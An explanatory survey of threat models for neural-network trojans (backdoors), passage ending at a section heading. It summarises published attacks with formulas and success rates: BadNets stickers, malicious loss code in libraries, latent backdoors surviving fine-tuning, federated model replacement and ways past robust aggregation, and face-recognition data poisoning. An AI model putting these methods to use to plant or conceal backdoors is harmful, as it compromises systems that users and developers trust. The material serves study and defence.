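# Threat models for neural-network trojans: what attackers know, access and inject, and how well the attacks work

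## What is a neural-network trojan, and what does a threat model have to specify?

A neural-network trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that somebody has built into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input has a particular pattern or property, called the trigger. The payload is what the model does in response. For example, an image classifier may return a class the attacker chose, and a language model may write text or issue a command the attacker chose. On other inputs the model works much as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. In one of the first demonstrations, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed-limit signs.

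Later attacks assume very different attackers. Some attackers can only slip examples into a dataset that another party will train on, while others run the whole training job or write directly to the memory of the machine that holds the model. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker achieved it. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and capability, and what the defender can inspect. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on trojan defences and found significant inconsistencies in their threat-model assumptions.

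### A second behaviour in the same weights

A neural-network classifier is a function F(x; θ), where x is the input (such as the pixel values of an image) and θ stands for the network's many adjustable numbers, called weights. The function returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, determines the function's general form, and the weights determine the exact function.

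Training is the search for good weights. The trainer has n examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, and a loss function L that is small when the prediction fits the label and large when it does not. The training algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest total loss:

θ = argmin Σ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the algorithm takes many small steps that each reduce the loss a little. The trainer then checks accuracy on examples held back from training. Training this way takes a lot of computation, so many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, sometimes replacing only the last few layers. A language model fits the same description if the "classes" are the possible next pieces of text.

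The minimisation does not depend on where the examples came from. If a few hundred of them show a sticker and have the wrong label, weights that also fit those examples will have a lower loss than weights that don't. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker who could change the architecture would add a second network beside the first to detect the trigger, and a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. But the user normally specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to find weights that make the ordinary network do both jobs.

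The attacker's two aims are easy to state formally. Let F be the clean model, G the trojaned one, T the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and t the target class, which is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Then

- G(x) = F(x) for every clean input x;
- G(T(x)) = t for every triggered input T(x).

This is essentially the definition in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), which uses R, for any chosen result, in place of t. Trained networks meet it only approximately, and much of the literature uses a weaker condition. In Gu and colleagues' set-up, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold, so the attacker, who cannot see that set, only needs to reach the threshold. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*,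 require the two models to have similar accuracy on clean test data. This is weaker than requiring them to agree, because two models that are each right on 95% of images can make their mistakes on different images and so disagree on up to 10% of them.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself is unchanged, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". To make an unmodified network misread the stop sign, an attacker must compute a sticker pattern that fools it. With a trojan, the attacker can pick almost any sticker, including an inconspicuous one, because the response to it is already in the weights. However, the attacker needs access beforehand to the model or to something that goes into it.

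Poisoning is the general word for attacks on the training stage, and trojans are only one use of it. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and routine performance monitoring usually reveals it, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few particular inputs, which need no alteration when the model is in use. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, cite an attack that makes a speech recogniser misidentify one digit when one particular person says it. They class both kinds as training-only attacks and set trojans apart, since a trojan requires the attacker to act both during training and when the model is in use.

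NIST makes the same point more strongly, saying that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. This is too narrow as a definition, because the same taxonomy includes trojans installed through the source code or the model's parameters. In all trojan attacks, the attacker changes the model in some way and the trigger later appears in an input.

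One recent use of the word "backdoor" falls outside even this wider description. In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), the attacker finds a bias that the victim's classifier already has, then builds a wrapper that prepares the inputs and reinterprets the outputs so that the classifier performs an unrelated task. This is misuse of a clean model, because the attacker changes neither the classifier nor its data, and inspecting the model's training history for tampering would turn up nothing.

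### What a threat model has to answer

A threat model has to specify what the attacker knows, which may be any combination of the model's architecture, weights, training data and training settings. Someone who downloads a public model, for example, has the weights without the data. Someone who plans to poison a company's next model may know roughly what data the company collects but nothing about the network. This second attacker often trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model, and designs the trigger on it, hoping it will also work on the victim's model. The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows about the defence, since an attacker who knows how the defender will look for trojans can design one to evade detection.

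NIST's taxonomy separates what an attacker can access or control from what the attacker knows. It lists six capabilities: control of some training data, control of the model's parameters, control of test data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which records whether the attacker can choose the labels of the poisoned examples. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker can choose them and might pair a triggered picture of a dog with the label "cat". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can't choose the labels, as happens when the victim does the labelling, and must use examples whose labels look correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds hardware as another point of attack, because flipping single bits in memory can alter a model after its developer has finished with it.

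Guo and colleagues divide attackers by whether they have full or partial control of training. An attacker with full control trains the model and can alter the data, the labels, the loss function and every setting. Under partial control, someone else trains the model, and the attacker interferes only with data collection and perhaps labelling. The split is crude, but it affects what defenders can examine. If the attacker trains the model, the defender never sees the training data and can examine only the finished model and the inputs it receives. An honest trainer can also screen the dataset.

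The threat model should also say how much the attacker can inject. The poisoning rate is the attacker's examples as a share of all training data:

poisoning rate = poisoned examples ÷ (poisoned examples + clean examples)

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples. The same rate can give very different counts, since 1% of a 50,000-image dataset is 500 images and 1% of a billion web pages is ten million. Guo and colleagues also define a rate within each class, which matters for clean-label attacks. If those 50,000 images fall into ten equal classes and the attacker alters 500 images, all in the target class, the overall rate is 1% but the rate within that class is 10%. Papers also use slightly different denominators. Gu and colleagues count the poisoned copies they add as a fraction of the original dataset, so their 10% is about 9.1% by the formula above.

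Finally, a threat model has to specify how the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input once the model is in use. Adding a few pixels to an image file requires control of the file, whereas putting a sticker on a road sign requires only access to the road, though the sticker then has to work at different distances and in different light. Some triggers occur in ordinary inputs, so the attacker can wait for one to appear.

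A complete threat model also describes the defender. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has received a model from an untrusted supplier and must check it before deployment. The developer has a small set of clean samples, a single copy of the model and no reference models, and can run the model but cannot look inside it. By the paper's count, most existing detection methods break at least one of these restrictions. Someone with the weights and the training set might easily find a trojan that this developer would miss.

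### Why "white-box" and "black-box" mislead

Authors often summarize all of this with one label: white-box for full knowledge or access, black-box for very little, and grey-box for anything in between. But different authors use these labels to measure different things.

Li and colleagues use "white-box" only for an attacker with full access to both the model and the training set. Their grey-box attacker has either a small part of the data or the finished model without its data. Their black-box category covers attacks on organisations that train in-house on private data, and they give two examples. In one, the attacker adds malicious code to a machine-learning library, and the victim's own training run then installs the trojan. In the other, the attacker has the considerable power to overwrite a running model's weights in memory, using malware. They acknowledge that the memory attack requires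 knowledge of the architecture, but still call it black-box because the attacker can copy the victim's system and reverse-engineer the architecture from the copy.

Abad and colleagues use black-box in nearly the opposite sense, for an attacker who has almost no access and influences the model only indirectly, for example by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that somebody photographs the signs for a training set. A white-box attacker has full access to the architecture, weights, training process and data, and every other attacker is grey-box. The table compares the labels in the 2020 survey with those that follow from the 2025 definitions.

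| What the attacker can do | Li and colleagues | By the definitions of Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model, with all its data | white-box | white-box |
| Use a finished model without its training data | grey-box | grey-box |
| Add examples to someone else's training set | grey-box | grey-box, or black-box if the route is indirect |
| Alter the victim's training code | black-box | grey-box |
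| Overwrite the weights in memory | black-box | grey-box |

Other papers use these terms in still other ways. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines white-, grey- and black-box attackers who differ only in what they know. All three can only add poisoned samples to the training data, so the "white-box" attacker has far less power here than in either survey. Guo and colleagues apply the labels to defences, according to whether the defender can see inside the model.

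The label "white-box" can even describe either a stronger or a weaker attack. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) deals with a trojan that no efficient test can find, even when the auditor has every weight and the training data. "White-box" there marks a stronger result for the attacker, whereas in the surveys a "white-box attack" is one that needs more generous assumptions about what the attacker has. A phrase such as "knows the architecture, adds 500 correctly labelled images, cannot see the weights" is longer than any of these labels but much harder to misread.

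### What the attacker wants the trigger to do

Most published attacks are all-to-one, meaning the model assigns any input with the trigger to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. With classes numbered from 0 to 9, for instance, a triggered 3 is classified as a 4, and a triggered 9 as a 0. A source-specific attack works only on inputs from chosen classes, so a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs without affecting other signs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer on a triggered input.

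Papers also use these terms inconsistently. Gu and colleagues use "single target" for an attack that sends one source digit to one target digit, which most later authors would call source-specific. Elsewhere, the term usually means all-to-one. Popovic and colleagues use "sample-agnostic" for all-to-one attacks, while Abad and colleagues use it for a trigger that looks the same on every input. These two properties are independent, because an attacker can compute a different pattern for each image and still send every image to one class.

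The attacker's goal affects how hard the attack is. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) compares goals on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. Existing attacks succeeded on 87.8% of triggered inputs with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. This is probably because a model with one target only has to detect the trigger, while a model with ten also has to identify the input's class.

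Source-specific attacks are also demanding because the trigger must fail on inputs from outside the chosen source classes. This restriction makes them harder to detect, as most defences look for triggers that work on every class (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022). The success rate covers only inputs from the source classes, so *T-Backdoor* (2026), which attacks networks that process event-camera recordings, also reports a false trigger rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that still set off the payload. With three source classes, its attacks succeeded on 79% to 84% of the intended inputs, but the false trigger rate was 27% to 41%, so the model had only partly learned to treat the source classes differently.

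### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers measure how well an attack achieves the attacker's two aims. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the trojaned model classifies correctly. It is only informative when compared with the accuracy of a clean model trained in the same way. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload.

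The second definition leaves open whether to count images that already belong to the target class, and this choice can change the ASR of the same trojan. Suppose an all-to-one attacker adds the trigger to every image in a test set of 10,000, divided equally among ten classes. If 4,500 of the 9,000 images outside the target class receive the target label, the ASR is 4,500 ÷ 9,000 = 50%. If the model also labels the 1,000 target-class images correctly, they too count as "classified as the target", and including them gives 5,500 ÷ 10,000 = 55%.

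Guo and colleagues leave the target class out. Popovic and colleagues keep it in, so that the denominator stays the same whichever class is the target, and point out that the difference is small when the ASR is close to 100%. For C equal classes, and a model that still recognises every triggered image of the target class, the relation is

ASR with the target class = ASR without it + (1 − ASR without it) ÷ C

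Counting inputs that already belong to the target class adds a tenth of a percentage point to a 99% attack success rate when there are ten classes. It matters much more for weak attacks and for tasks with few classes. In a two-class task such as spam filtering, a trigger that flips half of the non-target inputs scores 50% if target-class inputs are excluded and 75% if they are included. A trigger that does nothing still scores 50% if they are included.

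## What can an attacker do who controls all or part of the training?

The most powerful attacker assumed in the literature trains the model. Gu and colleagues describe a user who lacks the hardware for training and sends a dataset and a description of the architecture to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The trainer must keep to that architecture and meet the user's accuracy target, which might come from a simpler in-house model or a contract. The trainer is otherwise unrestricted and may add examples with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or write individual weights by hand.

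### Digits and road signs

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, and a network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the enlarged set.

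One series of attacks trained a separate network for each of the 90 possible pairs of digits, to classify triggered images of one digit as the other. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. An all-to-all attack had an error of 0.56% on triggered images. The attack still worked when the triggered copies amounted to only 10% of the original dataset. A larger share made the trojan more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

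MNIST is an easy task, and this trigger always appeared in the same place. Road signs are harder because they appear at many sizes and angles, and the network has to find the sign in a photograph before classifying it. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, which they pasted digitally onto the signs. The payload was to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

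| Sticker | Stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The average accuracies would probably satisfy most users, but clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell whichever sticker was used, and by 12 points with the bomb sticker. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, but the user in this threat model checks only overall accuracy.

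In another version, where the payload was any wrong class, the network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square, compared with 82.0% for the honest network.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, so a trigger that existed only digitally during training can work as a physical object. However, a single photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate or test the effects of distance, angle and weather.

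### Retraining for a new task

In the second scenario, the victim downloads a trojaned network and adapts it. Gu and colleagues simulated a user adapting a US sign network with the any-wrong-class trojan to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrains from scratch the fully connected layers, which turn those features into a class. All the Swedish training images are clean.

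Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network fired only when the trigger was present. Before releasing the network, the attacker can strengthen these neurons' response to the trigger by multiplying the weights that feed them by a factor k.

| Swedish-sign network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
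| From the trojaned network, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Without amplification (k = 1), the trojan survived only weakly, and the network still classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the Swedish network gives. Gu and colleagues single out k = 20 as a good trade-off, with a 25% drop on triggered images and a 3% drop on clean ones. The first figure matches the gap between this network and the honest one on triggered signs, but the second does not match the table, where clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 below that of the unamplified trojan. Beyond k = 50, the difference between clean and triggered accuracy hardly grows, so more amplification mostly lowers accuracy on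 both.

Gu and colleagues examined whether a victim might download such a network from the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was the most popular collection of pretrained models, with 39 entries. Its index was a wiki, so an attacker could add a model or redirect an existing link. The weights were usually stored on outside servers, which an attacker could break into. Many listings gave a hash, a short fingerprint that lets users check that a file has not changed, but 22 did not. One well-known model's hash didn't match its file, probably because its author forgot to update the listing, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. A hash also gives no protection if the attacker is the model's original publisher, who can supply a correct hash for the trojaned file. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures and trusted suppliers.

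### Tampering with the training code

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker with much more power than their attacks use. Apart from the amplification step, which edits weights directly, the attacks consist of adding mislabelled images and occasionally adjusting the step size or batch size when training failed to converge. Someone who could only add images to the user's dataset could have added the same ones. The digit and road-sign results are therefore mainly evidence about data poisoning, and they don't show how much an attacker gains from full control of training.

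The same mismatch between scenario and attack still occurs in *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which attacks models that classify rows of a table. The paper gives outsourced training as an application of its white-box scenario, in which the attacker knows the victim's model. But the attack works by altering part of a dataset, on which users then train their own models.

An attacker can also compromise the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who gets malicious code into the part of a machine-learning library that computes the loss. This attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model.

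For each batch of training examples, the malicious code computes the normal loss, ℓ_main. It then makes triggered copies of the examples, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a loss on those too, ℓ_trojan. It passes a weighted sum to the rest of the program:

ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_trojan

The victim's own optimiser then minimises this sum and installs the trojan. The dataset on disk stays clean, so screening it would find nothing.

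A blind attacker has difficulty choosing α₀ and α₁. The model won't learn the trojan if its weight is too small, and gets worse at its main task if that weight is too large. An attacker who runs the training can try several values, but a blind attacker's code has to find them by itself. It computes the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest. It then chooses the non-negative α₀ and α₁, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. This keeps one task from dominating the other. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the task with the larger gradient gets the smaller weight.

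On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a nine-pixel trigger worked on 99% of images, and clean accuracy was 65.3% with or without the trojan. When the victim fine-tuned an existing model, a single-pixel trigger also worked on 99% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%.

Because the code can compute a label for each triggered copy, the payload can do more than output a fixed class. One model normally recognized two-digit numbers, but it returned the sum of the digits when shown one trigger and their product when shown another. It was right about 95% of the time on both hidden tasks and 96% on the normal one. The automatic weights helped only modestly, since fixed equal weights gave 93% to 94% on the hidden tasks and 94.5% on the normal one.

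In another test, a model that counted faces in photographs also learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was turned off. It identified them with 62% accuracy, and its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. This case needs a stronger assumption than the others, because the malicious code must have access to the identities of the people in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could read the identities from the image's metadata or run its own face classifier.

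The attacker risks discovery because anyone can read the code. In 2020, however, the tests that came with three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, because each attacked batch needs extra computation. The code can limit both effects by acting only late in training or on a fraction of the batches. A user would notice the slowdown only if they knew how long training without the attack takes on the same hardware.

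### Trojans designed to survive fine-tuning

The Swedish-sign test showed how much less effective a trojan can become when the victim retrains the final layers. A normal trojan links the trigger to an output class, in the layer a victim is most likely to replace. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, avoid this by linking the trigger to an internal representation instead. They call the result a latent backdoor because the released model has no class for the trigger to act on.

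Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities. A company may later adapt it to control its doors, and the attacker wants to impersonate one of the company's employees. The attacker needs a few photographs of the employee, but no access to the company's data or training. The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker temporarily retrains the celebrity model to recognise the employee as well.
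2. The attacker picks an internal layer and records the typical output of that layer for photographs of the employee. Call this φ.
3. The attacker computes a trigger suited to the target and adjusts the weights so that any face with the trigger also produces an output close to φ at that layer.
4. The attacker restores the original final layer, which removes the employee from the list of classes, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to leave unchanged.

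In the third step, the attacker minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_k(T(x)), φ)

where the first term is the usual loss, F_k is the output of the network at layer k, T adds the trigger, D measures distance and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The company then trains new final layers on its own clean photographs. These layers learn that outputs near φ mean the employee. Since faces with the trigger also produce outputs near φ, the company has completed the trojan itself.

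Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The attacker had 45 to 50 images of the target in each task except the iris task, where it had three. In a harder version, the attacker had only one image.

| Victim's task | Attack success, several images | Attack success, one image | Clean accuracy, trojaned (several images) | Clean accuracy, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
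| US road signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

These success rates are for misclassification into a class the attacker chose, which the Swedish-sign attack never achieved. Clean accuracy held up on three tasks, but on faces it was 5.6 points lower than with an honest starting model, which a company comparing several public models might notice. The attack also worked with images from other sources. Smartphone photographs of US stop signs gave 100% success, and iris images cropped from online photographs gave 90.8%, though against a system with only eight users.

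These results depend on the victim leaving certain layers unchanged. In the face task, the trojan sat at layer 14 of 16, and success fell to 0% as soon as the victim fine-tuned any earlier layer. Yao and colleagues largely failed when they tried to place the trojan in earlier layers. A victim who retrained all the fully connected layers from scratch, as in the Swedish-sign test, would have overwritten layer 14 itself. However, people adapt existing models because they have little data, and in the face task, fine-tuning more layers on the same data lowered clean accuracy.

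### One participant among many

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leave their owners' devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, such as phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, called an update. The server then combines the updates into a new shared model. The attacker in this setting controls one or a few participants. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker fully controls a participant's data, training procedure and submitted weights, but cannot influence the other participants or how the server combines the updates.

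The simplest attack is to train on triggered examples and submit the result. This mostly fails, because the honest updates dilute the attacker's and the shared model soon forgets the trojan. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore scale up the attacker's update, a method they call model replacement. Let G be the current shared model, n the total number of participants, m the number selected in this round, Lᵢ the model that participant i has after local training, and η the server's learning rate. The new shared model is

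G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over i = 1, …, m

Suppose the attacker is participant m and has trained a trojaned model X. To make G′ equal to X, the attacker sets the left side to X and solves for the model to submit:

L_m = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over i = 1, …, m − 1

The attacker doesn't know the last sum, which contains the honest updates. But when the shared model is close to convergence, these updates point in different directions and roughly cancel. Dropping the sum gives

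L_m ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G)

The attacker multiplies the difference between the trojaned model and the current shared model by n/η. In the paper's experiments this factor was 100, so without scaling the attacker would have moved the shared model only 1% of the way to the trojaned one. If the server takes a plain average of the m submitted models, η = n/m and the factor is m. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor a little each round and watch the shared model for signs of the trojan.

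If the attacker sends the approximate update, the server's formula gives a new shared model equal to X plus an error of (η/n) times the sum of the honest updates. Early in training that sum is large and damages the trojan, but later it is small. This agrees with the experiments, in which the shared model soon lost trojans injected in the first rounds but kept those injected after round 1,000 of 10,000 for a long time.

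Bagdasaryan and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the trojan made it label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 participants, each with one Reddit user's posts, trained a model to predict the next word. The trojan made it complete a particular phrase with the attacker's word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both tasks, the user supplies the trigger without knowing it.

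One malicious participant, selected in one round, immediately raised the trojan's success rate to almost 100% with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Training on poisoned data without scaling failed completely under the same conditions. After the successful attack, the trojan's success rate declined at a speed that depended on the trigger. Trojans with common phrases faded faster, presumably because honest participants' data contained similar text, but even a trojan with a poorly chosen phrase lasted more than 20 rounds. The image test was narrow because each success rate is based on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three images.

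An attacker who controls more participants gets more chances to attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used scaling did as well with 1% of the participants as a data-poisoning attacker did with 20%. For word prediction, scaling with 0.01% of participants (about eight) was enough for a mean success rate of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants data poisoning needed to match this, with 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results section and 400 in the introduction. By either figure, scaling cut the number by a factor of at least 50.

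### Does robust aggregation stop it?

A server that inspects updates should be able to spot a scaled one, because it is far larger than an honest update. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that many federated systems were expected to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update and so prevents the server from inspecting individual ones. They added that where the server can inspect updates, the attacker can add a term to the training loss that penalises whatever the server treats as abnormal, then scale the update only as far as the server's checks allow. Goldblum and colleagues note that later attacks also limit the size and variance of their updates to get past such checks.

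Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. One such rule, Krum, adopts the single submitted model that lies closest to its neighbours. In the 2018 experiments, Krum made the attack easier. Honest models were widely scattered, so an attacker who submitted several models close to the current shared model was likely to have one chosen, without scaling up any update. Taking the median of each weight offered some protection, but it lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Capping the size of each update and adding noise also weakened the attack, but it still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to prevent the attack greatly reduced performance on the main task.

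Recent papers disagree about how serious the threat is, largely because they assume different attackers. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that most studies are too generous to the attacker. In their own tests, they select participants at random, let the attacker control only 1% to 10% of them, forbid it from scaling up its updates, and give participants unequal data, computing power and connections. The server uses plain averaging with no defence, which is realistic because 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list offer no protection against poisoning. Several attacks still worked well on images and text but were much less reliable on tabular data. On one dataset of shopping records, model replacement was largely ineffective.

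That result is consistent with the 2018 attack, because the derivation above predicts that the attack will be weak without the scaling step. Chen and colleagues rule out scaling because it noticeably reduced clean accuracy in their experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss, and the disagreement is unresolved. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, a defence paper, also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic (the 2026 paper calls it a stronger threat model).

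Random selection of participants hinders model replacement less than it hinders other attacks. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if 10 of 100 participants are selected per round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. Model replacement needs only one. A single malicious participant has a 10% chance of being selected in each round, and a 90% chance of being selected at least once within 22 rounds.

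Even when servers use robust aggregation, an attacker who plans for it can still succeed. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses natural-looking triggers, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue cap above a stop sign. The malicious participants train with a loss that keeps their updates close to the current shared model. The attack had a high success rate and reduced clean accuracy only slightly under plain averaging and four defences. These included Trimmed Mean, which discards the most extreme values of each weight, and Multi-Krum, which averages several models that lie close together. However, the attacker controlled about 10% to 20% of the participants, which is at or above the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which studies models that detect network intrusions, also reports that robust aggregation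 degrades under strong targeted trojans, and that fixed defences help only when the trigger is a small change to the input.

The number of malicious participants also explains most of the success of a popular variant, the distributed backdoor attack. Each malicious participant trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Earlier studies reported that this works better than one attacker with the complete trigger, but their comparison also changed the number of attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the two factors in 875 training runs. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when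 both versions were tuned equally. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image but not when they were close together. Robust aggregation filtered out split and complete triggers to a similar extent.

Lian and colleagues also found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed never tested whether the trojan lasts once the attacker stops sending updates. In one of the studies that did, the attack kept a success rate of 99.5% on MNIST after 120 rounds of honest training, but 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German road signs.

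## What can an attacker do who can only contribute training data?

Many attackers can supply training examples but, unlike a malicious participant in federated learning, can't run any of the training or submit weights. Such an attacker might be an employee on a data-collection team, or somebody who edits web pages that a developer will later scrape. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker of this kind, who doesn't know the architecture, the weights or the training set and can add only a few samples. The attacker chooses the labels for those samples, so this is dirty-label poisoning.

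### Poisoning a face recogniser

The victim in this scenario uses face recognition to control access to a building, and the attacker wants to pass as an authorised person. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. A network trained from scratch on clean frames identified 97.83% of test images correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%, a threshold that a security system might require.

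The simplest attack uses one photograph as the trigger. The attacker makes five copies, randomly changes each pixel value by at most 5 levels out of 255, and labels the copies with the target person's name. In all ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, the network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the target person. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The attack uses only five samples, but its trigger is very narrow. The tests varied only the noise, so they don't show whether a different photograph of the same person would work.

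Other attacks use a pattern that works on any face. One of them blends a pattern k into the whole image x:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The attacker can use a faint pattern (a small α) in the training data, where people might notice it, and a stronger one (a larger α) when the system is in use. With 115 poisoned images, a random-noise pattern and α = 0.2 in training, the attack succeeded on 1.8% of images when α in use was 0.1, 53.7% at 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.5. A cartoon pattern needed a much smaller α in training, but it is easier to see at the same α.

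Since nobody can wear a blended pattern, Chen and colleagues also pasted images of glasses onto the faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. The attack worked about as well when the glasses were faint (α = 0.2) in the training images and fully visible at test time. Accuracy on clean images was between 97.5% and 98.0%.

Chen and colleagues' main claim, that around 50 samples are enough, depends heavily on the pattern. When the glasses were faint in training, 57 images with large black-framed glasses gave an attack success rate of only 7.25%, and 115 images with medium ones gave 22.13%. With 577 images, all the glasses exceeded 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that purple sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face.

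The 57 extra images are only 0.01% of the whole dataset but about a tenth of the images with a typical target's name, because the dataset averages about 470 images per person.

For the physical tests, the researchers photographed five people from five angles wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses. In each test, the poisoned data contained 20 photographs of four of the people wearing the glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images. The fifth person then tried to fool the network. When the sunglasses were faint in the edited images, two of the five people succeeded in all their photographs with 40 poisoned images, but the other three never reached 100%, even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although with 80 poisoned images each person succeeded in at least one of their five photographs. The attack needed the real photographs as well as the edited ones, so the attacker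 has to find people willing to pose in the glasses.

### Why wrong labels give the attacker away

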